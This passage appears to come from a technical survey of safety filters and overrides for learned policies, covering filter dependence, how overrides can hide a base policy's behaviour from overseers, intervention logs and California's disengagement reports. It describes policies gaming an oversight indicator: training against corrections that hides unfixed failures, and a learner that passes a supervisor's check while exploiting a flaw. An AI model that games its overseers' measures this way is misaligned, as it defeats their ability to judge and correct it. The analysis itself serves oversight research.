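Changing an override can lower a policy's return even if the new override is just as safe. Suppose a state has a fatal action, a good safe action with reward 1 and a poor safe action with reward 0. The original filter replaces the fatal action with the good one, and the policy has learned to propose the fatal action every time. Engineers then install a filter that replaces the fatal action with the poor one. The system remains safe, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the return falls from 10 to 0. A policy that proposed the good action directly would have kept its return of 10.

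Recalibrating the filter can also make a robot behave less cautiously. If a policy always proposes 20 metres per second under a filter with a limit of 1, and engineers raise the limit to 1.5, the robot immediately drives at 1.5, a speed it never reached in training. A policy that had learned to propose 1 would keep driving at 1.

Zabounidis and colleagues replaced the exact mask with the network's own predictions of which actions were valid. The result depended on how they had trained the predictor. When training gave extra weight to errors likely to alter the policy's choices, the return in Craftax fell from 48.8 to 43.2, about the same as the 43.9 of a policy that had never used a mask. With a standard method that weighted errors on all actions equally, the return fell from 45.0 to 21.2. An approximate mask can therefore be adequate, but an engineer has to check which actions it gets wrong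 as well as how many.

Under a new rule, a policy trained with a filter is in much the same position as one trained without. Results can vary widely. In robot-arm tests with a blocked route, some policies lost most of their successes when Huang, Chang and colleagues added a filter, while one lost none. The proof by Oh and colleagues still guarantees safety if the new filter is perfect for the new rule, but the old policy may no longer be close to optimal.

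Copying a policy to a system with no filter removes the override. Yang and colleagues trained a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation with both a filter and a safety reward, then ran the real robot without the filter, partly because its position estimates were noisy. The robot steered around obstacles even when an operator's command pointed at them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, which a policy trained without the filter and the reward could not do. Yang and colleagues gave no success rates for these demonstrations and did not include a policy trained with the filter alone.

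Engineers can also train a new policy, or *student*, on the executed actions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that algorithms able to learn from another policy's data can treat the filter as an expert and store its corrected actions. In principle this removes the dependence, because the executed actions are all safe and a student that copied them perfectly would be safe without a filter.

Copying is never perfect, however, and with action projection even small errors can violate the constraint, because projection puts every corrected command on the edge of the safe set. If the limit is 1 and the executed command is always 1, a student whose errors fall equally on either side will break the limit half the time. Lowering the filter's limit to 0.8 while collecting the data would reduce this to about 2% of commands, if the student's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation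 of 0.1.

A student trained on masked text would also learn the mask's distortions. In the hospital example, the schema had no place for "not stated", so a missing blood type was recorded as O+. A student trained on those records would learn to write O+ for notes that don't mention a blood type, and would probably keep doing so after somebody corrected the schema. Training on text that fits a constraint doesn't necessarily do general harm, though. The Qwen model that Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned to suit their decoder did about as well without the decoder as the original model.

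### When dependence is acceptable

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may become dependent on its filter, and argue that this is no problem if the filter stays on. That is reasonable when the filter is permanent and reliable. For example, a game engine can always determine which moves are legal, and the shield for a hot-water tank is a small table that can run on the same chip as the controller.

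How reliable the filter has to be depends on how often the policy needs it. Suppose a robot makes 50 decisions a second, and its filter fails at random on one decision in 10,000. If the policy proposes a fatal action half the time, the robot will have an accident about every 20,000 decisions, or every seven minutes. If it proposes one only once in 10,000 decisions, the robot will have an accident about every 23 days. Real failures are often less independent. A dirty camera, for example, can cause errors in the policy and the filter at the same moment, so a policy that rarely proposes fatal actions may prevent fewer accidents than this calculation suggests.

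Dependence becomes a hazard when the filter can time out, when it needs information that only a simulator provides, or when other people will run the policy. For example, anyone who downloads a language model's weights can choose a different decoder, or none. In these cases engineers have good reason to use penalties or fading, and to test the policy in simulation with the filter off before relying on it. The choice is less clear when the filter will stay. A penalty can reduce performance on tasks where the best actions lie at the edge of the safe set, so an engineer who trusts the filter may prefer to train without one.

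## What overrides hide from overseers and what they reveal

A policy that depends on its override can look perfectly safe for as long as the override runs. Wang (2026), in *Who Earns the Safety?*, calls this the *filter-masking problem*: a record without violations may mean that the policy proposes safe actions, or that the filter keeps repairing unsafe ones. The worry about concealment rests on four claims:

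1. Overseers, such as regulators, customers and the developers themselves, often judge a system by its executed actions.
2. An override makes the executed actions of different base policies look alike.
3. Good executed behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the base policy is good.
4. The base policy matters whenever the override is wrong, absent or changed.

If all four claims hold, an overseer can approve a system that would fail as soon as somebody altered its filter. The fourth claim is the easiest to accept. Yang and colleagues, for example, found that their robot failed most of its tests once they removed its filter. Whether the other three hold depends on what the override does and what the engineers record.

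### How alike different policies can look

Wang tested controllers for the heating of simulated buildings. A barrier-function filter corrected each command, and then a "runtime guard" kept it close to combinations already logged as safe. At every step, a model of the building predicted how far the temperature would stray outside the comfortable range, once for the proposed command and once for the executed one. The averages for three of the seven controllers were as follows:

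| Controller | Violation if proposal executed | Violation after both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.736 | 0.302 |
| Small quantum-circuit policy, trained to need fewer corrections | 0.043 | 0.305 |
| Neural network trained to copy safe commands | 0.035 | 0.050 |

The first two controllers are almost identical when judged by executed commands, although the first one's proposals were 17 times worse than the second's. The neural network did better than both, so the corrections did not erase every difference. The corrections also made the quantum-circuit policy look much worse than its own proposals. An override can hide a policy's strengths as well as its faults. Similarly, a schema with no place for a refusal hides that a language model would have refused.

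The record of executed actions can also change while the policy stays the same. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested one robot policy with three filters. The robot collided in 65.6% of episodes without a filter, and in 49.0%, 35.7% and 27.3% with the three filters. Task success was 62.9% without a filter and 61.4% with the most protective one, so an overseer who counted only finished tasks would have missed both the collisions and how much the filters reduced them.

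### How much good behaviour it takes

Suppose policy A proposes an unsafe action once in 100,000 steps and policy B once in 10. Both run under a filter that misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000. If the misses are independent of the proposals, the system's failure rates per step are

$$\text{A: } 10^{-5}\times 10^{-3} = 10^{-8}, \qquad \text{B: } 10^{-1}\times 10^{-3} = 10^{-4}$$

An overseer who sees only failures can rule out B's rate at 95% confidence after $n$ steps without one, where

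$$(1-10^{-4})^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-4}} \approx 30{,}000$$

An overseer can tell A and B apart far sooner from a log of proposals. Within 29 steps, B has a 95% chance of proposing something unsafe, compared with 0.03% for A.

In general, if a policy proposes unsafe actions at rate $p$ and the filter misses a share $m$ of them, an overseer needs about $3/(pm)$ clean steps without the log and $3/p$ with it. The better the filter, the less its clean record reveals about the policy. For policy B on a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, the waiting times are:

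| Share of unsafe proposals missed | Clean steps needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All (no filter) | 29 | Under a second |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 10 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 30 million | A week |
| None | No number is enough | – |

In a test as short as ten minutes, good behaviour under a mediocre filter can provide quite a lot of evidence about the policy. Good behaviour under an excellent filter provides very little, although the policy also matters least while such a filter is running. The danger is that somebody will treat a long clean record under an excellent filter as a reason to loosen it.

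Real failures can be much rarer than B's. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, note that proving a difference in severe outcomes between driving systems takes hundreds of millions of miles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish a language model's reliability across settings.

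### The override as a measuring instrument

An override has to detect an unsafe proposal before it can block it, so each block gives engineers an observation of the base policy, labelled as unsafe and collected in real operation. With a filter that misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000, they get 999 such observations for every failure. They can see where the unsafe proposals occur and whether a software update has made them more common. Without an override, they would have only accidents and near misses to learn from, and nobody could safely run a policy like B for long enough to study it.

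An override that logs the actions the policy proposes can therefore reveal more about the policy than having no override. On this view, an override hides the policy's behavior only when nobody records those proposals or nobody looks at the record.

Aviation has a well-known example of the second. In February 1985, an engine lost power on a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings roughly level by holding the control wheel far to the left. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. The wheel's position had shown the size of the correction, but the captain was concentrating on the airspeed.

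Engineers also have to log the policy's preferences before a pre-shield or a token mask excludes any options, because both act before the policy chooses.

### What the log leaves out

An intervention log contains only the unsafe proposals that the filter caught. If the filter misses proposals at random, the log is nearly complete. But suppose policy A's unsafe proposals are rare and mostly involve glass doors, which the filter's sensor often fails to detect, so the filter misses half of A's unsafe proposals. Policy B's are frequent but crude, and the filter misses only one in a million. A then fails at a rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and B at $10^{-7}$. A fails 50 times as often, but the log contains 20,000 times as many interventions for B.

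When a policy and its filter share components, a single error can lead the policy to propose an unsafe action and the filter to miss it. One version of the filter built by Tabbara and colleagues processes camera images with the encoder of π0.5, a robot policy model. They tested it with scripted controllers, but if it were checking π0.5's own actions, one misread image could cause both failures. Training can also link unsafe proposals to misses. In the Simulation-Oversight task, one learner passed the supervisor's check and still exploited the flaw.

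A log also covers only the states that the override lets the system reach. Wang compared the quantum-circuit policy with an earlier version that had not been trained to reduce corrections. With the runtime guard on, the violations their proposals would have caused differed by only 0.0055 on average, but the gap was 0.333 when the guard was off.

In the same study, a neural network running with the guard on had the lowest violation from proposals and the smallest total correction of all seven controllers. When the guard was turned off, the network chose physically absurd combinations of commands, and its energy use rose from 586 kWh to 2.6 million kWh. An overseer would have had no reason to expect this from the two logged averages.

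Engineers can fill some of these gaps by using a slower, separately built test to check a sample of the actions that the filter allowed. They can also switch the filter off in a simulator.

### Choosing what to count

The usual indicators measure different things:

| Indicator | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | How often the override changes a proposal | How dangerous the proposal was, and how cautious the override is |
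| Correction size | How far the override moves a proposal | Serious dangers that need only a small correction, and rules the filter relaxed |
| Discarded probability | How much probability the model gave to forbidden tokens | Whether those tokens were harmful or just badly formatted |

The intervention rate depends on the filter as well as the policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the set of states in which each leaves the policy's command unchanged. A filter with a larger set intervenes less often, even if the policy and the safety guarantee stay the same. Tabbara and colleagues tested two filter designs on the same scripted controller in the same 50 scenes of a grasping task. One intervened on 17.7% of steps and the other on 8.8%, but their collision rates were similar, at 48% and 46%.

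An overly cautious filter can make the override rate useless for judging how dangerous a policy is. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested a filter for small drones whose satellite navigation was unreliable. When the filter assumed the largest possible position error, it overrode up to 100% of the policy's decisions. Safety did not measurably improve, so the high rate was not evidence that the policy had been dangerous.

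When a filter relaxes its constraints, as the humanoid filter used by Mohnot and colleagues sometimes does, a more dangerous proposal can lead to more relaxation without a larger correction. A useful log would therefore record the relaxation as well as the size of the correction. Systems with several layers also need a separate record of each layer's corrections. In Wang's tests, 85% of the total correction to the copying network came from the runtime guard, so the total was a poor measure of how well the network had learned the barrier condition.

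Discarded probability has an advantage over the other two, because it shows a tendency before the model acts on it. If a model gives forbidden tokens a probability of 0.1 at some step, overseers can see this without waiting for it to sample one. But the amount discarded doesn't distinguish an unusual space from a refusal, and a discarded 0.6 might be either. If the decoder always picks the most likely token, discarding 0.4 may not change the output. The warning can also come late. In the PyTorch example, the mask discarded more than 99% of the probability only after the model had started writing the outdated function name.

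### Shields that explain a block

Some shields already compute a better measure of severity. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ over the next $h$ steps as

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\;\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

where $P$ gives the chance of each next state $s'$, and $\text{risk}(s',h-1)$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from there. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold. If engineers stored this number with each blocked preference, they could separate near-certain disasters from borderline cases.

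Rieder and colleagues use the risks to build explanations from small decision trees. Suppose a vehicle is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator asks why the vehicle isn't allowed to keep its speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that braking is the only safe action below 5 metres. A third shows that if the vehicle kept its speed, it would reach position 5 and then hit the obstacle within two steps, even if it braked from there.

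This helps an overseer check whether the shield was right to intervene, but it doesn't explain why the policy preferred the blocked action. The risk figure is also based on the safest possible behaviour afterwards, so it understates the danger from a policy that would follow one bad action with another.

### When training targets the indicator

Penalizing corrections can help a policy learn, but it also changes how the log should be interpreted. Suppose the filter always misses the same 0.1% of B's unsafe proposals, perhaps because they all involve glass doors. Training with a penalty could eliminate every unsafe proposal the filter catches without changing the ones it misses. The intervention rate would fall from about one in 10 to zero, below A's, but B would still fail at a rate of $10^{-4}$, or 10,000 times as often as A did under the original assumptions.

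In a milder case from Wang's results, training to reduce corrections cut the total correction to a neural network's commands from 0.590 to 0.229. All of the reduction came from the runtime guard, whose share fell from 0.504 to 0.140, while the barrier filter's rose slightly from 0.086 to 0.089. An overseer who tracked only the total would have reported a large improvement, even though the predicted violation from executed commands tripled, from 0.050 to 0.159.

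Even a real improvement can have different causes. Mohnot and colleagues reduced the average correction to one humanoid tracker from 0.458 to 0.343 radians by adding penalties, and to 0.251 by giving it information about the constraints instead. The informed tracker was also more accurate and broke constraints less often, although its worst intrusions into the forbidden zones were deeper (13.5 centimetres against 11.3, at the 95th percentile). An overseer who saw only the fall in correction size could not tell which kind of tracker the training had produced.

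To help distinguish these cases, overseers could test the policy with a filter it has never trained under or examine which kinds of unsafe proposals have disappeared.

### Driver takeovers in California

When a safety driver takes control of a self-driving test car, the driver acts as the override, and the number of takeovers is a kind of intervention rate. California required companies to report these takeovers for years, so its regulator did not rely only on executed behaviour. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the old rules required companies testing cars to report each *disengagement*, in which the technology failed or safety required the driver to take over, but did not require this of companies with permits for commercial service. The new rules abolished these reports.

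California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they mixed precautionary and routine takeovers with real failures. The department changed its position during the consultation; its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) had proposed using disengagement totals and causes to support applications for driverless testing.

Companies must now report takeovers that respond to a system failure, miles driven, and cases in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane. These rules cover both testing and commercial services, and companies must also report hard braking by test cars. The new data will contain fewer harmless takeovers, but it may also contain less information about the base policy. If a driver takes over because a fully working system made a poor decision, the company may not classify this as a system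 failure.

Researchers disagree about how useful the old disengagement counts were. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats them as one of the most reliable public sources on how the technology is improving. It reports that Waymo's distance per disengagement rose from about 30,000 to 60,000 miles over four years, and equates the later figure to one potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles. This implies that between one in 12 and one in 50 takeovers prevented an accident, a fraction that can't be calculated from the counts alone.

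Lin and colleagues argue that such counts cannot rank companies, because each company chooses its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy. Overrides also differ between companies. A company could lower its count by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous without improving the car. A trend within one company is better evidence if its routes and driver instructions stay much the same.

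More detailed records make takeovers more informative. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) screened 5,781 takeovers for signs such as abrupt steering. People then reviewed 749 of them and found 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on the vehicle ahead. The 749 can't be used to estimate how many takeovers were dangerous, because several of the screening thresholds selected the most extreme 2% of cases, however mild those were. But the reviewers could identify what had gone wrong, and they found cases in which the log omitted a vehicle ahead or registered it late.

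### Tests with the safeguards off

The most direct way to learn about a base policy is to run it without the override. In simulation, engineers can repeat the same episodes with the filter on and off. Bolla did this with several robot policies. In one set of 500 pairs, the filter made 122 unsafe episodes safe and 7 safe ones unsafe; an average would show only the net improvement. In the comparison runs for one benchmark, the filter still looked ahead but could not act. This setup can record which proposed actions the filter would have blocked in the states the policy reaches by itself. Outside a simulator, carrying out those actions would have real consequences.

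Language-model developers also test without some safeguards. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.5 Instant* reports evaluations of the model without the system-level safeguards used in deployment. A 2026 Anthropic risk report discusses the properties of the company's models separately from those of its deployment safeguards. These practices count against the claim that overseers see only executed behaviour, although outsiders still depend on developers to run the tests and publish the results.

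"Safeguards off" can mean several things. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model refused far more harmful requests when its instructions included a refusal policy. The model reasoned about that policy, so this safeguard changed the model's choices rather than overriding them.

Developers may also remove the training that makes a model refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on "helpful-only" versions, which lack safeguards and other harmlessness training. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic also gave people drafting a bioweapons acquisition plan a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, and compared them with a group that had only the internet. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers.

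Testers can use a helpful-only model to find out what help a model could give if its refusals failed, but it is a different policy from the one the company releases. To measure how often the released model would produce output that a filter has to block, testers need to keep the model's training intact and switch off only the filter.
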